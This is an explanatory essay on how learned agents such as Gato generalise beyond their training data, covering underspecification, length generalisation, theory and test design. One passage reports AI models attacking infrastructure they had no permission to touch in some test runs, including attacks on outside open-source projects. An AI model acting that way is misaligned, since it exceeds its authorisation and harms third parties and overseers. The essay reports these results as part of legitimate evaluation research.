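# Generalisation of learned agents beyond their training distribution, and what testing can establish about it

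## What developers admit about how general agents generalise

In machine learning, generalisation is success on cases that did not occur in training. Every learned system depends on it to some degree, since no set of training examples contains everything that users will later ask for. An agent is a system that observes a situation, acts, and observes the result, over one or more steps. A general agent does this across many kinds of work, such as playing games, moving a robot arm or operating a computer. General agents depend most on generalisation because people give them tasks that nobody had in mind during training. People would like to know beforehand how well an agent will do on such tasks, but several developers have written in their own technical documents that they only partly understand how their agents generalise.

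DeepMind presented Gato in May 2022, and current agents do far more. Gato is still a good first example because its developers published the training method, the results on new tasks and their own reservations together.

### How Gato works

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a single neural network that plays Atari video games, captions images, holds simple conversations and stacks blocks with a real robot arm. Its architecture, or network design, is a transformer. Training sets the network's 1.18 billion parameters, which determine its policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from what it has observed. The architecture alone determines little about the policy, because the same transformer trained on other data would act differently.

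The training data covered 604 tasks: 596 control tasks, in which the agent has to move or steer something, and eight collections of text and images. For the control tasks, Reed and colleagues mostly recorded specialist agents that had learned by trial and error. They kept the episodes (complete attempts at a task) that earned at least 80% of the reward the specialist could sustain. Gato itself learned by imitation rather than by trial and error.

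A transformer processes an ordered sequence of small units of data called tokens, so the developers first had to convert everything into tokens. They split text into fragments from a list of 32,000, and images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Each button press became a whole number below 1,024, while continuous quantities, such as a motor's torque, were compressed into the range from −1 to 1 and sorted into 1,024 equal bins. Each episode then became one sequence containing the tokens of the first observation, a separator, the tokens of the specialist's action, the tokens of the next observation, and so on.

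Training adjusted the parameters so that the network predicted each token from the tokens before it. The quantity to minimise, the loss, was

L = − Σ mₗ · log p(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the network assigned to the token sₗ that came next, and mₗ is 1 for text and actions and 0 for images and other observations. The loss falls as the network assigns more probability to what the specialist did, and the formula has no term for winning the game or stacking the block.

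In use, Gato receives a prompt, which by default is part of a successful demonstration, and then a first observation. It produces an action one token at a time, and software converts the tokens into a button press or motor command. The environment then returns the next observation and the cycle repeats, with a context window of 1,024 tokens.

The training distribution is the range of tasks and situations an agent meets in training, and how often each occurs. For Gato, 254 tasks from DeepMind Lab, a collection of 3D worlds, supplied 9.35% of the training sequences, and Sokoban, a single box-pushing puzzle, supplied 1.33%. A task is in-distribution if it comes from the training distribution and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one. Sometimes the boundary is numerical. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) describes an agent that learns a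 route by following an expert bot. Bot speeds from 9.0 to 13.7 counted as in-distribution, and speeds of 7.2 to 8.6 and 13.8 to 16.4 as out-of-distribution. There is no such numerical boundary for the whole of Gato's training data, so calling a task out-of-distribution takes some judgement.

Gato did respectably on its training tasks. Reed and colleagues ran it 50 times on each simulated control task and scored it on a scale where 0% matches random actions and 100% matches the specialist. It scored at least 50% on more than 450 tasks.

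### Results on tasks outside training

Gato's developers held four control tasks out of the training data to test whether the agent could learn something new. They wanted to show it a demonstration of each task in its prompt, but an informative demonstration did not fit into the context window. They instead used fine-tuning, which trains a model further on a smaller, usually narrower, set of data. Each fine-tuning run used between one and 1,000 demonstrations of a single task.

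Gato's developers also tested which pretraining data helped with a new task. They compared models pretrained on all the data, only on data from the new task's domain, only on text and images, and on nothing. Because this meant training many models, they saved computing power by using a smaller version with 364 million parameters. The results were therefore obtained with that version, not the full Gato.

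| Held-out task | Best pretraining | Text and images alone, compared with no pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | All data | No benefit |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | All data, by a smaller margin | Worse |
| Collecting apples in the right order in a 3D world | Same domain sufficed; other data added nothing visible | Better |
| Atari boxing | None | Worse |

In boxing, the model did best when it was trained from scratch, even though the broader training data contained dozens of other Atari games. Reed and colleagues suggest that the game's images looked too unlike the rest of the data, and that text and images helped with the apple task because its 3D world looks fairly natural. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the results, and the paper gives no rule for predicting which of the four tasks would gain from broad training.

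The scoring was also generous. The developers tested each model every 100 steps during fine-tuning, smoothed the scores and reported the highest. A user who had to decide when to stop fine-tuning without repeatedly testing the model on the new task would probably get a somewhat lower score.

The robot experiments used the full model. In the standard task, an arm has to stack a red block on a blue one and ignore a green one. Without fine-tuning, Gato succeeded in 24.5% of attempts on one set of block shapes absent from training and 66.5% on another. A system trained only for this task succeeded in 23% and 66%. So Gato handled new shapes about as well as the specialist, though both did much worse on the first set than on the second.

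The developers then changed the goal to stacking blue on green. All the robot data in pretraining had shown red on blue. They collected 500 demonstrations of the new task on the real robot, which took two hours and 45 minutes, added some simulated ones, and fine-tuned Gato on them. Gato then succeeded in 60% of attempts, while a baseline trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%.

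That large difference shows that pretraining helped, but it measures adaptation after hundreds of new demonstrations. A zero-shot result, from a test on a new task without any further training or worked examples, would be a much stronger finding. The paper briefly covers Gato in new settings without fine-tuning, and those results are less encouraging. In early trials, putting demonstrations in the prompt gave no significant improvement over using no prompt. In simulated block stacking, the smaller version did better zero-shot after pretraining on one suite of physics tasks alone than after pretraining on all the data.

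### What the developers wrote about it

A model card is a short document in which developers set out a model's intended uses, tests and limits. Gato's card follows the framework that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). In its last entry, on future work, Reed and colleagues write that the interaction between the diverse domains of the training data and the "different affordances faced in evaluation" is "poorly understood". An affordance is an action that a situation makes possible for an agent, such as grasping with a gripper or moving a joystick in eight directions. The developers therefore did not understand well how the mix of training data interacted with the different actions available to Gato in testing. They add that ethical and safety risks may arise as capabilities grow.

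The wording is narrower than it may look. The developers do not say that Gato fails on new tasks or that nothing can be known about the matter, and they do not mention robustness or fairness in the entry.

Developers commonly check a model by computing its loss on data kept out of training, the validation loss, which does not require running the agent. In the card's entry on performance measures, Reed and colleagues say they left it out because it "did not correlate well with episode return on the held-out tasks". Return is the total reward in an episode, roughly how well the agent did. The card gives no cause, but the training formula suggests one. The loss measures agreement with a specialist in situations the specialist reached, while return depends on everything that follows from the agent's own actions, including small errors that lead it into situations no specialist reached. Whatever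 the cause, the quantity that training minimised was a poor guide to success on new tasks. Because this is a measured result, it is harder to dismiss than a general expression of caution.

Google DeepMind's public announcement of the paper, also titled *A Generalist Agent* (2022), gives the scores on training tasks but leaves out the held-out tasks and the caveat.

A year later, DeepMind repeated the "poorly understood" sentence word for word in the model card appended to *RoboCat* (2023), a paper on a robot-arm agent. The repetition is weak evidence that anyone had re-examined the question, though evidently nobody saw a reason to withdraw the sentence.

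Developers often give broad caveats about their models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of some 32,000 model cards, quotes one whose developers warn that their model "may not generalize well for all use cases". That is true of any model and gives users nothing to act on. In a more useful card from the same analysis, the developers expect poorer results outside biomedicine because most of their training data came from there. The 2021 report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, by Bommasani and colleagues, makes a similar point about robotics. In a passage that Reed and colleagues quote, it describes the field's data as "neither plentiful nor representative" of enough bodies, tasks and environments.

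*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes another DeepMind agent, which its developers tested on 1,000 held-out tasks generated by the same procedure as the training tasks. They note that such tests "can only give us information with respect to the pre-sampled distribution". A task can be new to the agent and still be in-distribution, so success on it does not establish whether the agent can handle out-of-distribution tasks.

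Recent documents differ in what they admit about generalisation. Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) describes tests on instructions for tasks outside the training distribution but does not say that generalisation is poorly understood. The most explicit recent admission is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on a model released in September 2026. In one test, OpenAI gave the model extremely hard hacking puzzles and planted a weakness in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked it in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI says this result "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary", since the test covers two planted services in unusual circumstances. Six days after publication, the company added a broader note: "the absence of observed failures does not establish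 reliability across settings". OpenAI calls improvements on tests that include situations outside the training distribution "some evidence of generalization".

The same system card shows that the zero does not hold for the model in general. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own simulated hacking challenges. GPT-6 Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking outside open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs in which the instructions did not mention internet access.

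### From "poorly understood" to "not guaranteed"

The conclusion that good behaviour on new tasks is not guaranteed does not follow from these admissions alone. People rely on many things they do not understand. For example, a buyer who tests 500 light bulbs picked at random from a large batch learns a good deal about the batch without knowing any physics.

But the buyer learns only about the batch that was tested. The results help with bulbs from another factory only if the buyer also knows something about how the two factories compare. Similarly, to know how an agent will behave on an out-of-distribution task, someone must either test it on that task or have a good enough theory of how training produces behaviour to predict the result. *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022) describes part of what such a theory would need, a measure of what each architecture can represent and a measure of what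 each task demands, and treats both as unsolved. OpenAI's case for its 2026 model also rests on test results rather than such a theory. Without tests or a theory, there is no basis for a promise about the agent's behaviour. The problem is worse if many different policies fit the training data equally well, which is known as underspecification.

The conclusion does not imply that the agent will fail. Gato's 60% on the new stacking order shows that training can carry over well. Nor does it imply that people must understand an agent completely before relying on it, since tests on a well-chosen sample of tasks can replace a good deal of theory. Some developers surely write such caveats mainly to protect themselves, but the boxing result and the validation loss are findings, and they would support the same conclusion without any caveats.

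### Performance, robustness and fairness

"It works on new tasks" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

Performance is how well the agent does, by a stated score, on a stated range of tasks. Robustness means keeping performance acceptable when conditions change, including when someone changes them to cause failure. Anyone who claims robustness has to specify which changes they mean and what counts as acceptable. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) finds that papers on robustness to deliberate attacks often test particular types of attack without discussing whether the results extend to others. It credits the developers of RobustBench, a robustness benchmark, with warning that scores on it may not carry over to data from a new domain or to novel attacks.

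Fairness here means the absence of unjustified differences between groups of people in how well or how harmfully a system works. Any claim about fairness needs to name its measure, because different measures can give conflicting results. Demographic parity requires a system to give favourable decisions to each group at the same rate. Equalised odds requires its rates of correct and mistaken favourable decisions to match across groups. These requirements can be very different if the groups differ in the share of people who qualify. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* cites several papers that use one such measure without justifying the choice or mentioning the alternatives.

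An agent can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a household robot carries out 90% of spoken requests in a test. If nine users in ten have a common accent and the robot succeeds with them 95% of the time, it could succeed only 45% of the time with everyone else and still average 90%. Because an average can hide such a gap, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* recommends breaking results down by group. The robot could also score 90% and fail every request at dusk, if it was tested only by day. A useless robot that fails all users equally often would still pass a test for equal success rates.

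Google's 2025 card lists "lack of robustness to environmental factors" and "performance disparities" as separate risks. The tests it describes concern generalisation and instruction following, and none compares groups of people. For Gato, Reed and colleagues measured performance at length and robustness in a few respects, such as new block shapes, but they report no measurement of fairness. They do report that the text and image data include racist and sexist material, and that they did nothing about the resulting bias beyond filtering out sexually explicit content.

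## Why good training results leave behaviour on new tasks open

A small example shows how very different policies can fit the same training data.

### One training set, four policies

An agent stands in the middle of a corridor with a door at each end, and one door hides a reward. The agent sees a lamp above one door and a mat in front of one door, then walks left or right. In every training episode the lamp, the mat and the reward are at the same door, and the agent soon finds the reward every time.

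There are four possible arrangements of lamp and mat, and training covers two of them. Four policies get both of those right:

| Policy | Both left | Both right | Lamp left, mat right | Lamp right, mat left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the lamp | left | right | left | right |
| Follow the mat | left | right | right | left |
| Go left if they disagree | left | right | left | left |
| Go right if they disagree | left | right | right | right |

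An agent that follows the lamp and an agent that follows the mat will go to different doors the first time the lamp and the mat are placed apart. Neither a million more training episodes nor held-out episodes of the same kind would distinguish these agents beforehand, because all four policies fit such episodes equally well.

Suppose also that when lamp and mat disagree, every possible placement of the reward is equally likely. Every policy in the table then finds the reward in half of the new cases on average, and no other way of learning from the training episodes can do better. In 1996 David Wolpert proved a general version of this, one of the no-free-lunch theorems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states that, for problems with two possible answers, every learning method gets 50% of unseen examples right when averaged over all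 possible problems with equal weight. A related theorem shows that for every learning method there is some task on which it will probably do badly, although another method would get everything right.

Wolpert's theorem reaches its bleak conclusion by weighting all possible tasks equally, but real tasks are not spread so evenly. Goldblum and colleagues explain the difference using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Most conceivable data have no program much shorter than themselves. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of strings of a given length can be shortened by k bits or more, so at most one in 524,288 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. The theorem therefore averages over problems that are nearly all noise. Real data are much more regular, and Goldblum and colleagues were able to use trained networks to compress the labels of image collections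 and of most of the tables they tried.

They also distinguish a task that a method cannot learn from an out-of-distribution case on which a trained model fails. So the theorem shows that training data alone never determine the outcome on unseen cases, but it does not show that agents must fail on new tasks.

When several policies fit the training data equally well, inductive bias determines which one the agent learns. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) quotes Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of inductive bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the training examples. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) lists its sources in a neural network, including the architecture, the initial parameters, the optimisation algorithm, the loss and the point at which training stops. These can favour a policy for reasons unrelated to what the designer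 wanted. An agent with a camera might follow the lamp rather than the mat because a bright spot is easier to detect. If the designer cared about the mat, the agent would still be good at walking down corridors but would use that skill for the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

### Same test score, different behaviour elsewhere

The corridor is an invented example of underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) looked for it in real systems, mostly image and language models of the time. Their definition also requires the different models to score about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

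The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns: the rate β at which an infected person infects others, and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early data therefore determine this difference, but not β or D separately. For instance, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. But the peak share of the population infected at once is about 30% in the first case and under 5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data, the forecast depended on the initial value of D used in the fitting.

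Neural networks have far more unknowns. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets chance elements of training such as the initial parameters. The researchers then ran what they call stress tests on the copies, using altered images and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in unusual settings.

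| Test | Mean accuracy of the 50 copies | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet test | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Heavily changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Heavy pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

Earlier work had also found lower averages, but the large spread between copies was new. Copies with nearly identical scores on the standard test differed about 24 times as much on pixelated images. Picking the copy with the best standard score would not have helped much, because the correlation between standard scores and scores on altered images was too weak to distinguish from zero. The spread depended heavily on the kind of change, and on ObjectNet it was only about twice as large as on the standard test.

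A larger classifier with much more pretraining did better on average, but its copies still varied. They averaged 55.5% on pixelated images, with a spread of 0.8 points. On images with changed contrast, their spread was 1.9 points, larger than the smaller model's. In medical imaging, ten copies of a model for detecting eye disease varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test.

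Underspecification is closely related to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in training but not in the intended use. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they already considered cancerous, so relying on the ink improved the classifier's score. The fault is in the data, and we would expect every well-trained copy of the classifier to rely on the ink. In the corridor, by contrast, following the lamp and following the mat score equally well, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

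Some shortcuts also depend on the random seed. The researchers trained 100 versions of a language model to work out whom a pronoun refers to, again varying only the seeds. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between each version's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Retraining with several seeds can therefore expose some shortcuts that a standard test misses, but not a shortcut that all the copies share, such as the ink.

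### Why agents have a further difficulty

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer per image, an agent acts repeatedly, so it can correct itself or make things worse. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that ordinary reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, gives an agent little reason to learn to correct itself.

In one thought experiment, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a map. With enough practice, it reads all the training zoos' maps perfectly, so training favours the map. But it may misread the map of a new zoo. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek, even though peeking was the worse policy in every training zoo.

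Ghosh and colleagues measured the effect in a game where an agent guesses which of ten categories a small picture of clothing belongs to. The agent guesses until it is right and loses a point for each wrong guess. An agent trained with a standard algorithm always gives the same answer to the same picture, which is ideal on pictures it has learned. If it gets a new picture wrong, it repeats the wrong answer until the episode ends. An agent that rules out its wrong guesses can make at most nine wrong guesses per picture. Both agents did equally well in training, but the standard agent did worse on new pictures.

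The general account uses a Markov decision process, or MDP, which describes an environment by its states, the possible actions, the rewards and the chances of moving from one state to another. If the agent cannot observe the whole state, the process is partially observable, a POMDP. After limited training, many environments are still consistent with everything the agent has met. Putting the agent to use is then like drawing one of these environments at random without telling the agent which one it is in. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP, because what is hidden is a gap in the agent's knowledge, even if the agent can see everything around it. The return to expect from a policy π in use is

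J(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ]

Here J_M(π) is the average return of the policy π in environment M, and the expectation is taken over the environments that remain plausible given the training data D. The equation assumes that the initial beliefs about possible environments were correct. Standard training instead maximises the return in the training environments alone.

In the corridor, the best policy under this uncertainty is to try one door and, if nothing is behind it, walk to the other. The agent can't learn this from the training episodes, because the first door is never wrong in them. The argument applies even if the new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones. The difficulty can be reduced, however. The researchers trained a group of policies together to approximate the better objective, which raised test scores on several games in Procgen, a benchmark of automatically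 generated video games.

An agent's errors also change what it sees next. If an agent has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake it cannot recover from, it has only about a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without one. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, show how small errors can grow in a transformer that predicts a planet's path. They gave it 50 true positions and then fed its own predictions back to it for the next 50. The errors started small but built up, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding moderate random noise to the training positions helped greatly, because it trained the model on imperfect inputs.

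### What the architecture contributes

When several policies fit the training data, the architecture might still narrow the choice in a predictable way. Researchers often test this with inputs longer than any in training, because they can change a task's length exactly while keeping everything else the same. Success on these inputs is called length generalisation.

How well a transformer handles inputs longer than those it was trained on depends on its position encoding. Attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to each other, does not by itself register their order, so designers usually add a signal for each token's position or the distance between tokens. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) compared four such encodings, and a version without any, on ten tasks such as copying, sorting and addition. In most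 tasks all versions were perfect or nearly so at the trained lengths. At greater lengths their performance differed, and the version without position encoding did best overall. That version can still infer positions because each token attends only to earlier ones. Rotary encoding, now the usual choice in large language models, did poorly. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) had already reported a task on which two encodings performed about equally at the trained length but one was much worse at double that length.

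A natural explanation for poor performance on longer inputs is that they contain positions absent from training. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) supports this explanation. Its method gives training sequences position numbers drawn at random from a much larger range, so that training includes high numbers. On one task, a model trained this way on sequences of up to 40 tokens did well on lengths from 41 to 500.

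Unseen positions cannot be the whole explanation, though. In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) kept the input at 256 tokens and changed only the delay before the model had to copy something. Every version trained on delays of 15 to 25 tokens was accurate within that range. Outside it, models with rotary encoding again did worst and models without positional encoding did best. Training on a wider range of delays helped, but with diminishing returns.

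Despite these results, leaving out position encoding is not always better. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to add numbers of up to 40 digits, and it got over 98% of 100-digit sums right. It used a learned position encoding called FIRE, randomised positions, digits in reverse order and a letter in front of each digit to mark its place. The version without position encoding did worse, and without the letters every encoding failed. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) still describes ordinary transformers as struggling with longer binary sums unless they get such hints.

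The 98% was also the best result from ten runs in which Zhou and colleagues changed only the initial parameters. All ten models were perfect at the trained lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. This is another example of underspecification, this time with the architecture held fixed.

The training procedure also affects how well a model generalises. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on texts of about 2,000 tokens and tested them on texts two to four times as long. With weight decay, a common technique that pulls parameters towards zero, performance on the long texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then declined. Without it, performance peaked at 44,000 steps with a score 55% higher, but later fell to almost half of that peak. Dropout, which randomly blanks out parts of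 the network's internal signals during training, slowed the decline considerably. With dropout in a suitable place, a modified three-billion-parameter model trained on 4,000-token texts could find a hidden item without error in texts 64 times as long.

Most of these are small models built for one kind of task, so their scores can't be used to predict what a large commercial agent can do. They are good evidence both that architecture matters and that it isn't enough on its own to predict behaviour on new inputs. Architecture may matter even less for image classifiers, since very different ones often lose accuracy in much the same pattern when conditions change.

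### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

Longer inputs test how far a skill extends, whereas Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried to find out which rule a model had learned. Their inductive-bias probe starts with a candidate account of how the data arise, such as Newton's laws for planets. The researchers generate many small data sets consistent with this account, fine-tune the model on each, and examine its predictions for the remaining cases. If the model has learned the account, it should make similar predictions for situations that are similar under that account.

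Researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect), but when probed it showed little inclination towards Newton's laws. When the researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet, its predictions were poor. They then had a program search for the formula that best matched those predictions. Under Newton's law, force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the squared distance. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The search found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, distances and velocities, so the search itself worked.

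Vafa and colleagues also compared architectures. When models had to track a walker on a line of five cells, every architecture's top prediction was always a legal move. But on a score for treating equivalent situations alike, where 1 is perfect, an LSTM (an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step) reached 0.78 and the transformer 0.48, a difference that the standard test of legal moves missed. In the board game Othello, the transformer had the highest such score and the LSTM the lowest, so the LSTM's advantage did not carry over.

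In their planet study, Liu and colleagues respond to these findings and blame much of the failure on how the original model received its data. Each coordinate was sorted into one of 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and noisy training inputs, and varied how many past positions the model was given. When it was given two, they could read the gravitational force from its internal values almost perfectly. When it was given 100, they could read the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. The two-position model resembles Newton's approach, and the 100-position model resembles that of Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses without explaining them.

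Encouragingly, a simple design choice steered the model to the deeper rule, but the designers knew which rule they wanted. The ellipse model also made more accurate long-range predictions, so anyone choosing by test score would have picked it over the force-based model, which was closer to the law. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the force-based model would cope with radically new situations.

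A model can solve almost every new case in a test and still fail on cases that look easier. In the 15 puzzle, a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small GPT, the type of transformer behind ChatGPT, from scratch on a million solutions to randomly scrambled boards. It failed on only two of 3,000 new boards. Memorising cannot explain this result, because there are over ten trillion possible boards. But given a board one move from the solution, the model made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so these failures could not be spotted from its confidence.

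Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards probably included none. Every training solution passed through a board one move from the end, but only after a long series of moves, and the model never started from such a board. An almost finished puzzle was therefore a new task for this model, though few people would think of it as one for an expert solver. The model's score on 3,000 random boards did not reveal this.

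### How much existing theory explains

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that long-established theory already explains most of the supposed mysteries of how neural networks generalise. One of them is that large networks can memorise random labels perfectly, yet do well on new examples when trained on real labels. Older theories that penalise a network for everything it could fit cannot explain this.

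Wilson's explanation is a soft inductive bias, a preference for some solutions that does not rule out the others. He illustrates it with a polynomial, a sum of powers of x, that can include very high powers but with a penalty that increases with the power. It fits a line when the data lie on one and uses the higher powers when the data are more complicated. On his account, large neural networks have a similar preference for simple solutions, which helps them because real data have the regularity that Goldblum, Wilson and colleagues describe.

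The theory gives numbers. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ · √[ (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n ]

where R̂(h) is the average error of model h on n training examples, R(h) is its expected error on new ones, Δ is the range of possible errors, and P(h) is a weight given to the model in advance. Models that compress to a small file can have a high weight. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a model that compresses to 1,000 bits has an expected error at most about 8 percentage points above its training error. At 10,000 bits the margin is about 26 points. Wilson cites a bound of this general kind that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. This is a real guarantee, and it answers the question of how such a large model can avoid merely memorising.

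But the guarantee covers only new examples from the same source as the training data. In the corridor, following the lamp and following the mat both have zero training error and equally short descriptions, so the formula gives both policies the same bound. The bound holds for both in corridors where the two policies lead to the same actions, but it doesn't apply where they lead to different ones.

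Wilson does not claim that deep learning is fully understood. He also cites bounds for networks applied to kinds of data they were not designed for, such as image networks applied to tables. Those networks first learn from labelled examples of the new problem, so the bounds do not cover zero-shot performance. In other experiments he cites, researchers drew parameters at random until a set fit the training data, and still got competitive results on new examples. This suggests that the details of training matter little within the training distribution. But the results on weight decay and random seeds show that those details mattered a great deal for longer inputs, so the finding does not carry over to that case.

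Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) review three mathematical theories of generalisation in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*. All three assume that training and test data come from the same distribution. When the distributions differ, they write, "no guarantees are available in the general case".

Guarantees are possible in special cases, if someone can specify how the new inputs relate to the old ones. The best-developed example is input length. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that training certain simple transformers on long enough inputs ensures success on longer ones, provided that shorter inputs can reproduce what happens inside the network on the longer ones. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) extends such results to deeper networks and relates the number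 of training examples to their length; a few long examples can be more useful than many short ones. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) has theorems on combining models that also apply to longer inputs, but only if their assumptions still hold at that length and each model already does its own part there. Someone would have to check both conditions. For a task such as clearing a table in an unfamiliar kitchen, it is hard even to state the corresponding conditions.

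## Building tests from tasks the agent has not met

Where no theorem covers a new task, someone has to try the agent on it. To build such a test, the tester states how the tasks differ from training, checks that they are new to the agent, chooses how to produce them, and finds out how well people and very simple programs do on the same tasks.

### Stating what differs from training

The term "out-of-distribution" applies equally to a robot in a room with unfamiliar wallpaper and to a robot with an entirely different job. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a more exact description. They start from a single step of interaction. The environment is in a state s, the agent receives an observation o and takes an action a, and the environment then moves to a new state s′ and gives a reward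 r. The probability of the whole step is a product of five parts. For an agent that acts on its latest observation alone, the product is

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

A distribution shift requires a change in at least one of these parts. A warehouse robot could meet all five:

| Component | What it determines | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
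| Starting states | Where an episode begins | The shelves stand in a new arrangement |
| Observation mechanism | What the agent perceives of the state | The camera has a different lens |
| Policy implementation | How the learned policy produces actions in practice | The network runs in compressed form on a cheaper chip |
| Dynamics | What happens after an action | The floor is wet and the wheels slip |
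| Reward | What counts as success | Careful handling now matters more than speed |

The taxonomy distinguishes a policy from its implementation because learning is supposed to change the policy. It also records when a change happens. The robot may move to a new warehouse after training, the floor may become wet during a shift, or both may happen.

Differences in the data an agent collects do not identify what caused them. A robot that has learned a better route will pass different shelves, so its logs will look different even though nothing in the warehouse has changed. In an experiment, the researchers know the cause because they made the change themselves. Wibowo and colleagues leave open how to find an unknown cause from the data alone.

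The researchers tried three standard learning algorithms in small grid worlds and changed one component or another during the run. The ranking of the algorithms depended on which component changed, and no algorithm did best under every change. Good results with rearranged shelves are therefore weak evidence of how an agent will handle wet floors. They also examined a selection of published studies and found that each covered only some of the components, and that none changed the observation mechanism or the policy implementation.

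The taxonomy describes the kind of change but not its size, so moving one shelf and rebuilding the whole warehouse both count as new starting states. A new task also usually changes several components at once. An unfamiliar video game has new pictures, new rules and a new goal, although when Gato's developers asked it to stack blue on green instead of red on blue, they changed little except what counted as success. A tester who wants to know why an agent fails should change one component at a time. Testing whether an agent can take on new work requires changing many at once, and the tester then can't tell which change caused a failure.

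### Checking that the tasks are new

A test is contaminated if the training data contained its tasks, or anything close enough to them to help. Gato's developers could list all 604 of its training tasks. Nobody can make such a list for a language model that learned from a large part of the internet, so testers must rely on indirect evidence and precautions.

The ARC-AGI tests show how contamination can get past careful precautions. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first of them in 2019 to measure how well a system learns from very little data. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised solutions to other puzzles help little. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports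 top scores only on puzzles it has not published. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this policy as a protection against overfitting and contamination.

These precautions make it hard to memorise the answers, but a developer can still train a model on puzzles of the same kind. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a simple way to do this. A model writes new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones. Millions of such puzzles can cover the possible rules so densely that every private puzzle resembles a training puzzle. The private puzzles are then in-distribution, even though the model has never seen them.

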